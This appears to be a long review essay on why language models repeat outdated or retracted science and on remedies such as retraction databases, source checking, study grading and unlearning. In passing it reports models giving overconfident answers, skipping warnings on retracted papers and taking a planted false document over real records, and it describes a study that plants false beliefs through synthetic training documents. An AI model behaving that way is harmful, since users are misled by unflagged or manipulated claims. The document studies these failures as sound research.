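Most developers don't publish the text they use to train their models, so researchers can rarely trace an outdated answer to its source. Evidence on the causes comes mainly from open models, whose training data anyone can search, and from experiments in which researchers control the text they give a model. Researchers have proposed four main causes: old claims appear more often in training text, corrections appear in separate documents, training rewards agreeable answers, and journals publish too few negative results.

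### Models remember what recurs

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, news stories and textbook summaries. If models learn frequent statements better than rare ones, they should know old conclusions better than new ones. Vladika and colleagues propose this explanation, although their MedChangeQA scores showed at most a slight bias towards old verdicts. They looked for signs of it by searching Dolma, a public collection of training text, for the title of every Cochrane review in their dataset. Newer reviews had fewer mentions, with both the mean and median falling almost steadily by year of publication.

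Older reviews appear more often in Dolma, but the search can't show that the extra mentions cause outdated answers. Vladika and colleagues did not check whether models gave more outdated verdicts on the reviews with the most mentions. They searched Dolma because they took it to be the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, but OLMo 2 did slightly better on the latest verdicts than on the outdated ones. Dolma may also be the wrong collection, because *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) names a different one as OLMo 2's training data, although the two probably overlap.

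Other studies use citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training text. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). Accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations, and GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,200.

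By those thresholds, a model should recall the much-cited 1998 ego depletion paper almost perfectly, but barely recall the 2021 test by Dang and colleagues and recall little of their 2025 test. The comparison is loose, because Niimi studied one model and one field, and recalling a paper's title is different from recalling its finding. GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors best and publication years worst. A model that can't recall when two papers appeared will have trouble identifying which supersedes the other.

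Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They found a much weaker link, with a correlation of only 0.15 between a model's memory of a paper and the paper's citations. The correlation was 0.06 for the 2023 papers and 0.19 for the 2024 papers, which had hardly any citations when developers trained the models. The median paper had 24 citations, well below the point where Niimi saw recall improve, so there may have been little memory to measure. The title questions were also flawed if they followed the published example, which includes the paper's title in the question.

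These are all correlations, and a famous paper may differ from an obscure one in ways other than frequency. Nadkarni and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by restarting two versions of OLMo 2 from early points in their training and altering the next stretch of text. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they replaced every document that mentioned both terms with an unrelated one. The models then learned fewer of the targeted facts, while their knowledge of other facts barely changed. When they instead moved documents containing both terms to an earlier stretch, the models learned those facts sooner.

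Repetition therefore only partly causes learning. Even with no joint mentions in that stretch, accuracy on the targeted facts stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document containing either term, which was 17% to 44% of the text.

Repetition can also teach a model something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, and the model typically began to answer in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000. Implausible claims needed more. These numbers come from concentrated extra training on one claim, so they don't show how many mentions it takes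 for a model to learn an outdated finding in ordinary training.

Attributing the claim in the documents to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. If ordinary training works the same way, a replication by 23 laboratories gets no extra weight for its size, and its influence depends on how often people write about it. Style may matter more than the source. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some measures, and *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on conflicting texts learned more readily from formal ones. That would put a critical blog post at a disadvantage against the journal article it discusses.

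### When the wrong answer is more common

An outdated finding usually competes with a newer one in the training text. Krestnikov (2026) studied this kind of competition in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random and each problem appeared once with each kind of solution, the largest of the main models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared in nearly every setup.

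Frequency then determined which solution the models preferred. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models rated the false solution as more probable than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90%. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would rate the more common solution higher in every pair, so these results don't show that models exaggerate the majority view.

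Outdated findings are more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because many authors repeat the same conclusion. But Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and are trained on text that includes reasons for and against a claim.

There is also some evidence against a simple frequency account. *MemoReason* (2026) reports how much worse an OLMo 3 model answered questions about documents when invented names replaced the real ones. If frequent exposure strengthens a model's knowledge, the drop should be larger for documents with often-mentioned names, but there was no clear relationship (r = −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This evidence is weak, because how often a name appears is a crude measure of how often a particular fact appears.

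### A correction is a separate document

When a journal retracts a paper, the articles that cited it stay the same. A model trained on them learns the claim from many documents and the retraction from a few, if any. Gracia estimates that peS2o, the collection of academic papers within Dolma, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 115 of the 145 papers in a checked sample (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model might still learn about some of these retractions from news stories or other websites.

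Errors in internet standards also persist on the wider web after they are officially corrected. Gracia found 60 officially corrected errors that websites in a sample of training text still reproduced. Pages collected after an error was reported contained the corrected wording for only two of the 60. Claude did nearly all the reading and classifying for the study, with little human checking. Gracia also doesn't show that any model's answers came from these datasets.

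Corrections can build up slowly. Suppose 900 passages in a model's training text state a finding as fact before a large replication fails. Over the next few years authors write 300 more, and one in five mentions the failure, about the rate Hardwicke and colleagues found for ego depletion. Only 60 of the 1,200 passages would then mention the failure.

| Invented count | State the finding without the failure | Mention the failure |
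|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 900 | 0 |
| After the replication | 240 | 60 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 |

Only 5% of the passages mention the failure. If authors kept writing this way, the share would approach 20% but never reach it. Even if every author mentioned the failure from the day it became public, half of the passages would mention it only after 900 new ones had been written.

*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) explains that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting each piece of text, whatever its date or source. Newer statements therefore get no extra weight. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) gives the example of a basketball player who changed teams. A model trained on both "plays for the Cavaliers" and "plays for the Lakers" may average the two and have little confidence in either.

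Models can use dates and correction labels when the prompt includes them. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than chance. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task very easy, and they were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what effect labels in training data would have.

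A language model may not learn that a paper was retracted from a single notice in its training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted documents into OLMo 2's training once each. This raised the probability of each word or word fragment by about 2% on average, an effect that was clear across thousands of documents but tiny for each one. Variety probably matters too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model 20 invented facts one after another, then tested it on the first 19. It answered 37% of questions correctly when the training had used varied examples of each fact, but only 3% when it had repeated a single statement. Textbooks, lectures and news stories present a famous finding in varied ways, while many retractions get only a short notice.

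A correction also has to repeat the claim it denies, and a weak model may pick up the claim but miss the denial. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt named the wrong city as a country's capital. Changing "is" to "is not" had little effect on the smallest model's tendency to answer with that city, but reduced it by 42 percentage points in a 12-billion-parameter model. The denial had less effect when other text separated it from the question. This test concerned prompts, and current models handle negation much better, so missed denials are at most a small part of the explanation.

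Even a model that has learned both the claim and the retraction may fail to connect them. Someone who asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity doesn't name a paper, so the model would have to connect the claim to the paper and the paper to its retraction. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that required both, unless they could write out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to combine facts without writing out the steps barely emerged even when models with 8 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens.

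Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help if the reasoning includes a check on the source. But a missing link between claim and paper can't explain the whole problem. When Thelwall gave three open models the titles and abstracts of famous retracted papers, the models only had to connect each paper to its retraction, and they still usually failed. Thelwall suggests that models usually either fail to retain retractions or store them in a way that titles and abstracts don't bring up, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

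### Training for answers people like

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgments of which answers people prefer. If people prefer confident, readable answers, this training could teach the model to leave out conflicting evidence. It could also make the model more likely to agree with a claim in the user's question.

Vladika and colleagues counted words in each model's answers to their 16,501 medical questions. GPT-4o used the word "studies" in 13,493 answers but "journal" in only 7 and "Cochrane" in 2, while Qwen 2.5 used "journal" in 4,620. They suggest that GPT-4o learned its vague style, as in "studies have shown a positive effect", from preference training. The evidence for this is indirect, and the two models also differ in size, training text and developer, any of which might explain the contrast. The style matters because readers can't check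 the date or later history of a study that the answer doesn't name.

Niimi repeats a common argument that preference training penalizes "I don't know". Gracia's results are consistent with it. When five models answered questions from memory about the 59 corrected passages of EU law, they said they didn't know in only one of 295 answers. But the prompt was short and encouraged an answer, and Gracia didn't test the same models before their preference training.

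Researchers could test whether preference training contributes by asking an open model about the same discredited findings before and after that training and checking whether it endorses more of them afterwards. Without such a test, this cause remains a hypothesis. Preference training also isn't needed to explain why models repeat common errors, because Krestnikov's models had none and still favoured a false rule when it was more common. It may better explain why answers sound too certain.

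### Publication bias and the null result gap

The literature would mislead a model even if every author cited it carefully, because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Chauhan measures the problem with the null result gap, written Δ:

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan assumes that 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear as successes and takes a replication rate of 36% from a 2015 project that repeated 100 studies, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan estimates the gap at about 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology.

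The gap between the share of results that are significant and the share that replicate is a useful measure of how much a literature overstates its success, but its size depends on the criterion for replication. In SCORE, about 90% of the results in a subsample of papers were significant and 49% of the tested papers replicated by the usual criterion, a gap of about 40 percentage points. The gap would be 61 points by SCORE's strictest criterion and 15 by its most lenient. This measure also counts every failed replication as a false hypothesis, although some replications miss real effects.

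Chauhan then asks how much an automated research system might widen the gap. The amplification index multiplies three numbers, one each for searching the literature, writing up the evidence and evaluating the result:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Each number represents how much a stage favours positive findings, with 1 meaning no effect. Chauhan concludes that a standard system could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18, but says the numbers are rough estimates rather than measurements from a working system.

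The estimates rest on loosely related research. The 1.4 for search comes partly from evidence that researchers are more likely to publish strong results than null ones. That bias shapes the literature before any search begins, so the index counts it twice. The 1.3 for writing draws on Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models broaden claims, which isn't the same as favouring positive results. The 1.2 for evaluation draws on biases of AI judges, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, which would favour positive findings only if they usually came first.

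The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1. Chauhan shows that the index stays above 1 with more cautious numbers, dropping to 1.52 or 1.33, but the definition prevents it from ever falling below 1. A search tool that found a failed replication most authors had overlooked would reduce the distortion, and the index cannot represent a reduction.

Chauhan also gives a second version of the index that includes the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22, and warns that the result isn't a probability. It can't be a wider gap either. If 36% of hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if the system presents every hypothesis as a success, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1.14. Multiplying the odds would avoid this problem. Odds of 92 to 8, multiplied by 2.18, correspond to about 96%, which would widen the gap only from 0.56 to 0.60. So even if the three multipliers were right,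 most of the distortion would come from the literature rather than the system.

### Which causes would make models worse than the literature?

Publication bias alone would make a model as overconfident as the papers it draws on, but no more. Any extra error has to come from how the model learns from or uses those papers, and Chauhan's multipliers are guesses about that extra error.

Repetition can add errors if a model favours the most common statement too strongly. Suppose one in five authors mentions a failed replication. A model that reproduced the literature exactly would mention it in one answer in five, but a model that always gave the most probable answer would never mention it. Tests on retractions hint at this effect. GPT-4o mini never mentioned a retraction in thousands of reports on problematic papers, whereas about one in twenty later citations in PubMed Central did. The comparison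 is only suggestive, because grading a paper is a different task from citing it. The smaller share of critical citations in models' writing would also fit this explanation.

Because corrections appear separately from the claims they correct, models should lag furthest behind people who check their sources. A systematic reviewer who looks up each study on the journal's website will see any retraction notice, but a model working from memory can't do that check. The gap should be much smaller between models and researchers who cite from habit, since most of those researchers don't mention retractions either.

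Preference training could explain why some models made broader claims than the original text when Peters and Chin-Yee gave them a single abstract to summarize. The other causes can't easily explain this error, because the frequency of old claims and the absence of corrections should matter little when the abstract is in the prompt. But training data also includes many press releases and news stories that exaggerate research, and models could have learned to exaggerate from those. Chauhan proposes testing models on matched positive and null findings, which would at least show whether they omit null findings more often when both are equally available.

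## Do search, retraction data and retraining fix the problem?

Corrections usually appear in different documents from the claims they correct, so the obvious fix is to find the corrections and show them to the model. A research tool can look up retractions, prefer newer papers or grade the quality of each study. Developers can also change the model itself, for example by training it to forget a discredited claim. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in controlled experiments and others hardly at all.

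### From the journal to the answer

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice. The publisher should then report the notice to Crossref, an organization that registers identifiers for journal articles and shares information about them with other software. According to Crossref's *Registering updates*, only the notice's record identifies the retracted paper, and Crossref's software has to add the link to the paper's own record. It can't add that link if the publisher doesn't report the notice.

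Publishers often did not report retractions to Crossref. By September 2023 they had registered just under 14,000, while the Retraction Watch database, whose staff check each entry by hand, held 43,000, according to Science Editor (2024). Crossref acquired the database that month and now distributes its entries alongside the publishers' own, so a tool can get both from one place.

Retraction Watch and Crossref still list different papers. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) counted 60,247 retracted papers in Retraction Watch's data in August 2026 and 78,907 in Crossref's, with 58,449 in both. A tool using only Retraction Watch would have missed 20,458 papers that Crossref listed, and one using only Crossref would have missed 1,798 that Retraction Watch listed. The large overlap is weak evidence that either list is complete, because Crossref now passes on Retraction Watch's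 entries.

Spelling mistakes can also hide a retraction. One publisher labelled an update "retration", so software that searches the labels for "retraction" will miss it, even though the paper's title begins with "RETRACTED". Such errors are rare. Tesseract Academy found invalid labels in fewer than one in 1,000 of Crossref's update records.

Many tools get their data from a catalogue of papers rather than directly from Crossref. OpenAlex, a large free catalogue, rarely misses a retraction that Retraction Watch lists. Tesseract Academy found only 22 unmarked papers among 20,779, and Gracia found that OpenAlex had marked 392 of 397 randomly chosen papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex's more common error is marking retraction notices as retracted research, which it does for about 95% of notices. A tool that deletes everything OpenAlex marks as retracted would therefore also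 delete most of the notices explaining what went wrong.

Other databases miss many more retractions. Retraction Watch's *A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing* (2024) describes a search for 441 retracted public health papers in 11 databases and similar resources. Fewer than half of the roughly 2,800 records found identified the paper as retracted.

Some comparisons overstate how many retracted papers databases fail to label, because they count retraction notices that were mislabelled as retracted papers. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) reports that Scopus, a large commercial database, lacked a retraction label for 32% of the items it covered that at least one source called retracted. But a manual check of 201 items from the combined list found that 59 were retraction notices, so many of the items Scopus left unlabelled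 may not have been retracted papers.

Aaron Tay found that scite's assistant could summarize a paper without a warning even when scite's own index marked it as retracted. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the well-publicized retraction of the mentorship paper but missed one that had attracted almost no discussion, probably because it relied on discussion of a study in later papers. Undermind caught the obscure retraction because the paper's title in its data included the word "RETRACTED".

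Uploaded files bypass the databases. Tay gave retracted papers to NotebookLM, ChatGPT running o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three summarized them without a warning, even when "RETRACTED" ran across the whole page. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may detect the stamp, but a copy downloaded before the retraction won't have one, so a model would have to look up the paper's status. Tay suggests that tools should do this using the identifier in the uploaded file.

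### What toolmakers changed after the 2025 tests

Consensus made the best-documented fix when it added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. It had used 18 of the 21 retracted papers in MIT Technology Review's June 2025 test, but cited only five of them in August. Consensus often gives different answers to a repeated question, but that variation could hardly explain so large a drop.

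The other companies reported less. Elicit was removing papers that OpenAlex marked as retracted and was still adding other sources of retraction data. Ai2 said that its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said only that it did not claim to be 100% accurate.

No independent test since these changes seems to show whether they worked. The test by Labenbacher and colleagues overlapped with Consensus's repair, so it can't show how the tool performs after the repair. The case for connecting a research tool to retraction data therefore depends mostly on one comparison using 21 papers.

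Toolmakers also have to choose between hiding retracted papers and labelling them. Scopus AI hides them, and Tay recommends hiding them by default, with an option to show them with a clear warning. Hiding protects a reader who asks a general question, but it doesn't help someone who has heard about a retracted study and wants to know whether to trust it. If the search results omit the study, the model may rely on what it learned in training and describe the study as sound.

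Hiding a retracted paper also leaves the papers that relied on it. Tesseract Academy counted 43,683 citations by other authors to 391 heavily cited works after those works were retracted. It proposes a warning on every citing paper, modelled on a service that American lawyers have used since 1873 to check whether later courts overruled a decision. But authors sometimes cite a paper to criticize it. Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper, which helped start the modern anti-vaccination movement, was cited 1,171 times after its retraction, surely in many cases as an example of discredited research. A tool that treated every citing paper as unsafe would warn readers away from some of the papers that best explain what was wrong with the retracted work.

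### Looking up failed replications

Journals don't mark failed replications, so a tool needs another source for them. One is an atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a community of researchers who promote open and reproducible research. For example, its entry *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* covers a paper by Kosinski, whose work GPT-5.1 cited in the citation experiment as evidence that language models can reason about what others think. The entry lists one replication, by Ullman in 2023, and records its outcome as "failed".

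A tool that found this entry could have warned the reader, but a good summary needs more than one word. When Ullman made small changes to the tasks, the models no longer succeeded. This is good evidence that the models had not mastered the general skill, but it doesn't show that Kosinski's original results would fail to replicate on the same tasks. An entry on ego depletion would need even more detail to cover both short and long tasks.

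The fixes that toolmakers described in 2025 covered only retractions. MIT Technology Review, Tay, and Labenbacher and colleagues did not test whether tools mention failed replications. A database also cannot help with a finding that nobody has tried to replicate.

### Why newer isn't always better

A simple way to avoid outdated research is to rank recent documents higher. Models may already do this without being told to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3, as rerankers, which improve the order of results from an initial search.

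Fang and colleagues had each model rank 100 passages by relevance to a query, then added an invented publication date to every passage and had the model rank them again. The dates were one year apart, from 1926 for the passage originally ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last. Adding them moved one passage by 95 ranks and made the top ten results 0.8 to 4.78 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries.

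The effect is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Each rank corresponded to one year, so a shift of 4.78 years in the average of ten passages could come from replacing just one of them with a passage about 48 places further down. Ranking purely by date would have shifted the average by 90 years. Passages also moved far fewer than 95 ranks on average, from 1.8 for GPT-4o to 5.3 for Llama 3 8B.

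The design also makes any change look like a preference for newer work. The top ten passages had the ten oldest dates, so even a random replacement would be newer. It may also be sensible to doubt that a passage from 1926 answers a modern web query. In a second experiment, which gives clearer evidence, Fang and colleagues showed four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then dated the passage the model had chosen 1980 and the other 2025. The models changed their choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Some of the original choices may have been so close that any added text would have reversed them.

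Preferring newer documents helps when one document officially replaces another, as a new edition of a medical guideline does. Independent studies don't replace each other this way. A small new study can be much weaker than a large older one, and a recent review can be as one-sided as the 2024 one on ego depletion. Dates on web pages are even less reliable, because a site can change its "last updated" date after fixing a typo. Dates are most useful to a model for showing the order in which findings appeared, because it can then check whether the newer work tests the older claim.

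### How much of the literature can agents find?

Search can correct an outdated answer only if it finds the relevant papers. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. They recorded 3,815 papers that the surveys had sorted into categories, an average of 53 per survey. They gave each survey's topic to seven research agents, which plan and run many searches before writing a report.

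The agent running OpenAI's o3 found 20.9% of the experts' papers, the highest share. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%. These agents found more of the experts' papers mainly by listing more papers overall.

If an agent had a 21% chance of finding each paper, independently of the others, it would have only about an even chance of finding at least one of three important replications. But a large replication may be easier to find than an ordinary paper, and a search for criticism of a specific claim should be more likely to find one than a search on a broad topic.

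TaxoBench probably underestimates how many useful papers the agents found. Two experts surveying the same topic won't choose exactly the same papers, but Zhang and colleagues count a good paper as a mistake if the original survey omitted it. They also count papers published after the survey as mistakes, so finding newer evidence lowers the share of an agent's choices scored as correct. Comparing the original survey with a second one by different experts would show how much of the gap is ordinary disagreement. Without that comparison, the 21% figure is good evidence that agents' reading lists differ greatly from experts' lists, but weaker evidence that agents miss four-fifths of the essential literature.

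Finding more papers also doesn't guarantee a more critical answer. In the citation experiment by Liu and colleagues, live search hardly changed how often GPT-5.1 cited work for contrast.

### One misleading document

An agent may find the right evidence and still accept a misleading summary of it. *DRNoise* (2026) describes 100 tasks based on invented business records. In one, the agent has to name the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No accurate document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates with delivery records. Two separate sets of these records lead to the same answer.

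In the second version of each task, the researchers added one false document that stated a wrong answer directly, such as a trade magazine's review naming a different supplier. Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4, from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82% to 1% for MiMo v2.5. GPT-5.4 found at least one accurate record in every task, but it searched an average of 4.5 times when the false document was available, compared with 7.1 times when it wasn't.

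The researchers then tried several changes with GPT-5.4, using a single run in which it had answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false document present.

| Change | Correct answers with the false document |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A general instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records | 64 or 67, depending on the wording |
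| One accurate document that states the right answer directly | 63 |
| All the original records in the prompt, with no search | 91 |

The more detailed instructions worked well partly because they warned about the kind of document that was false. An ordinary user wouldn't know which kind to distrust. The last row is more encouraging. GPT-5.4 could usually work out the right answer when it had all the evidence, and most of its failures came from how it searched and when it stopped.

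Scientific corrections are often easier to use than these records. The abstract of a failed replication usually states the result, so the fourth row is a closer comparison than the first. GPT-5.4 still answered more than a third of the tasks in that row incorrectly. A confident but outdated review is closer to the original task, because the reader may have to compare many studies to find that its conclusion is wrong.

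The false document's apparent source made some difference. GPT-5.4 answered 35 tasks correctly when the false claim came from an anonymous forum post that expressed some doubt, but only 12 when it came from either a trade review or an official audit report. So a model may discount an obviously weak source but distinguish poorly between sources that all look respectable, as most journal articles do.

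### Grading the quality of each study

Instead of leaving the model to judge how trustworthy each paper is, a tool could grade papers before anyone asks a question. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that does this for medical research. Kurate works in four stages:

1. It collects the paper and related documents, such as the trial's registration, its protocol and any retraction notice. This stage uses fixed rules.
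2. Language models extract details that need interpretation, such as which outcome the researchers had planned to treat as most important. They have to link each detail to a passage in the text or mark it as unavailable.
3. Kurate scores the study on eight points: statistical power, whether the design can show cause and effect, preregistration, selective reporting, quality of measurement, advance planning of the analysis, transparency, and conflicts of interest. It combines the scores into a grade from A to F.
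4. It decides whether to include the study as evidence, exclude it or ask a person to review it. A serious problem can exclude a paper whatever its grade.

Comparing a paper with its registration is particularly valuable because a paper can look flawless while reporting a different main outcome from the one its researchers registered. A model given only the paper can't detect the change.

Vowels and Cummins ran Kurate on 4,347 papers, of which 3,913 reported randomized trials. Kurate included 225 papers, excluded 2,287 and marked the other 1,835 for human review. It excluded 72 of the 280 papers graded A, so a reader who saw only the grade could be misled.

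Kurate's extraction stage was tested on 60 documents that experts had already labelled. It matched their labels in 91% of cases for trial protocols and 79% for published results. It did worst on some of the details that matter most for judging a result's strength, matching the experts on 63% of confidence intervals and 57% of explanations of the sample size in published results. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because many numerical passages contained more than one number.

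This test shows that Kurate can find most of the relevant facts, but not that its grades are right. A better test would compare the grades with experts' overall judgments, or check whether high-graded studies replicate more often. Grading studies on preregistration could also be unfair to older research. Leading medical journals began to require trial registration only in 2005, so a sound trial from 1990 may lose marks for lacking registration, which was rare at the time.

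### Removing a claim from the model

Search and grading leave the old claim in the model's stored knowledge. Some researchers have tried to remove it with "unlearning", which is extra training that makes a model less likely to give certain answers. A typical method adjusts the model to minimize

*L* = average of log *p*(answer) on questions to forget − λ × average of log *p*(answer) on questions to keep

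Here *p*(answer) is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, and λ sets how strongly the training protects other knowledge.

In August 2026, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested several such methods in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They used two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B, and claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote two sets of questions with different wording, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim, the model should have failed both sets.

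The table shows the results for 141 claims from retracted papers. "Related papers" means questions about earlier work that the retracted papers cited. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Reworded questions | Related papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before training | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
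| OLMo 3, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 3, negative preference | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3, before training | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3, negative preference | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference, which follows the formula above, made the models worse at the trained questions, but they kept most of their ability to answer the reworded ones. The claim was still in the models, so a user who phrased the question differently would probably have received it.

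Negative preference optimization, which treats the original answers as undesirable while protecting other knowledge, made Llama 3 fail most questions in both sets. But Llama 3 also lost nearly 18 points on related papers and 14 on MMLU. When Paul and colleagues trained it on the other set of questions instead, it lost 3 points on related papers and 8 on MMLU. With medical claims, the same method lowered its MMLU score by 17 to 22 points. The MMLU score is probably the better guide to unintended damage, because the training was designed to protect knowledge related to the papers.

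Even perfect removal of retracted findings might be the wrong goal. If a model retains no information about a retracted trial that reported a benefit from a supplement, it can't warn someone who asks about that trial. Removal may also erase a claim that other studies support. A model that could report both the claim and its history would be more useful. As a step toward this, Gracia suggests attaching correction and retraction records to documents before training, but does not test the effect on a trained model.

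### When a reason disappears but the conclusion stands

Suppose a journal retracts one of ten trials that found a drug effective, and the other nine are sound. A model should stop using the retracted trial but still say that the drug works. In November 2026, Park, Lim and Choi tested this kind of reasoning in ten open models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 (*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*).

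In Park and colleagues' simplest task, the model chooses among three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score wins. They first tell the model that candidate B has priority, and it correctly chooses B. They then withdraw that statement and ask again. B also has the highest score in half of the cases, so the answer should change only in the other half.

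All the models' first answers were correct. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same, because they often abandoned a conclusion that still had good support. Writing a short explanation before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. The models had similar trouble on two of the three harder sets of reasoning problems.

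The wording may have caused some of these errors. In conversation, someone who withdraws a statement and repeats the question is often hinting that the first answer was wrong. Some models also seem to have misread the withdrawal as removing B from the competition. But a model could make a similar mistake with a real retraction by taking the notice to mean that the paper's claim was false.

When the answer should stay the same, instructions to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four sets of problems. In ChronoEvo, a prompt that gave newer evidence priority also produced only small gains.

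Extra training helped much more on the type of problem it covered than on others. When Park and colleagues trained five of the models, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 32 to 53 points on average, depending on the set of problems. But a model trained only on the candidate task improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other sets. Training on scoring rules, which improved the calibration of Ibis0, also transferred poorly to new areas. In both cases, the models may have learned to handle a particular kind of problem without learning a general way to weigh evidence.

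### Which remedies have the best evidence?

This ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each remedy improves answers, which is different from how useful the remedy might become.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the model the right documents and their current status | Large gains in separate tests on laws, research reports and business records | A search has to find the documents first |
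| 2 | Connect research tools to retraction data | Consensus went from using 18 of 21 retracted papers to 5 | One small test in 2025 |
| 3 | Tell the model how to check its sources | Large gains in DRNoise with detailed instructions | General instructions help much less |
| 4 | Train the model to revise conclusions | Large gains on familiar puzzles | Little improvement on other puzzles |
| 5 | Grade the quality of studies | Kurate extracts most details correctly | No evidence yet that its grades improve answers |
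| 6 | Connect research tools to replication databases | No direct test | Most findings have no replication to look up |
| 7 | Prefer newer documents | Models respond to dates, but their answers may not improve | A newer study can be weaker |
| 8 | Remove individual claims | Tests in which the claim survived or the model lost other knowledge | It also removes what the model needs for a warning |

Search has the most support of these remedies because Gracia, Prior and colleagues, and Singha Roy and colleagues all found large effects, each with different material. All of these tests gave the model the relevant material, so they show what the model can do after a successful search.

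Consensus's fix ranks above detailed instructions, even though its test was smaller, because it was tested on real retracted papers in a tool that people use. DRNoise tested detailed instructions on invented records, and the best instructions were written by someone who already knew about the trap.

Replication databases may deserve more attention than their rank suggests. Retractions are far rarer than findings that would fail to replicate, so even perfect retraction data would leave most unreliable findings without a warning. A simple first test could be to ask one research tool about a mix of findings that did and did not replicate, with and without access to the FORRT atlas, and see whether access makes its answers about both kinds more accurate.

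## How should a summary weigh the age and quality of evidence?

After a model has found every relevant study and identified the retracted ones, there is still the question of how much weight to give each study. Medical reviewers have written rules for this, and statisticians have formulas for parts of it. Most of these methods would work as well for a model as for a person.

### How medical reviewers rate certainty

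GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how sure reviewers can be about a treatment's effects. Over 100 organizations use it, including the World Health Organization, and Cochrane requires it in its reviews. The handbook chapter by Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, sets out four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low.

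Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome, not each paper, so one treatment can have several ratings. For example, nine trials of compression stockings on long flights gave high-certainty evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots. The evidence on inflamed surface veins was of moderate certainty, because the results were compatible with no benefit. The evidence on swelling was of low certainty, because the trials used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the assessments.

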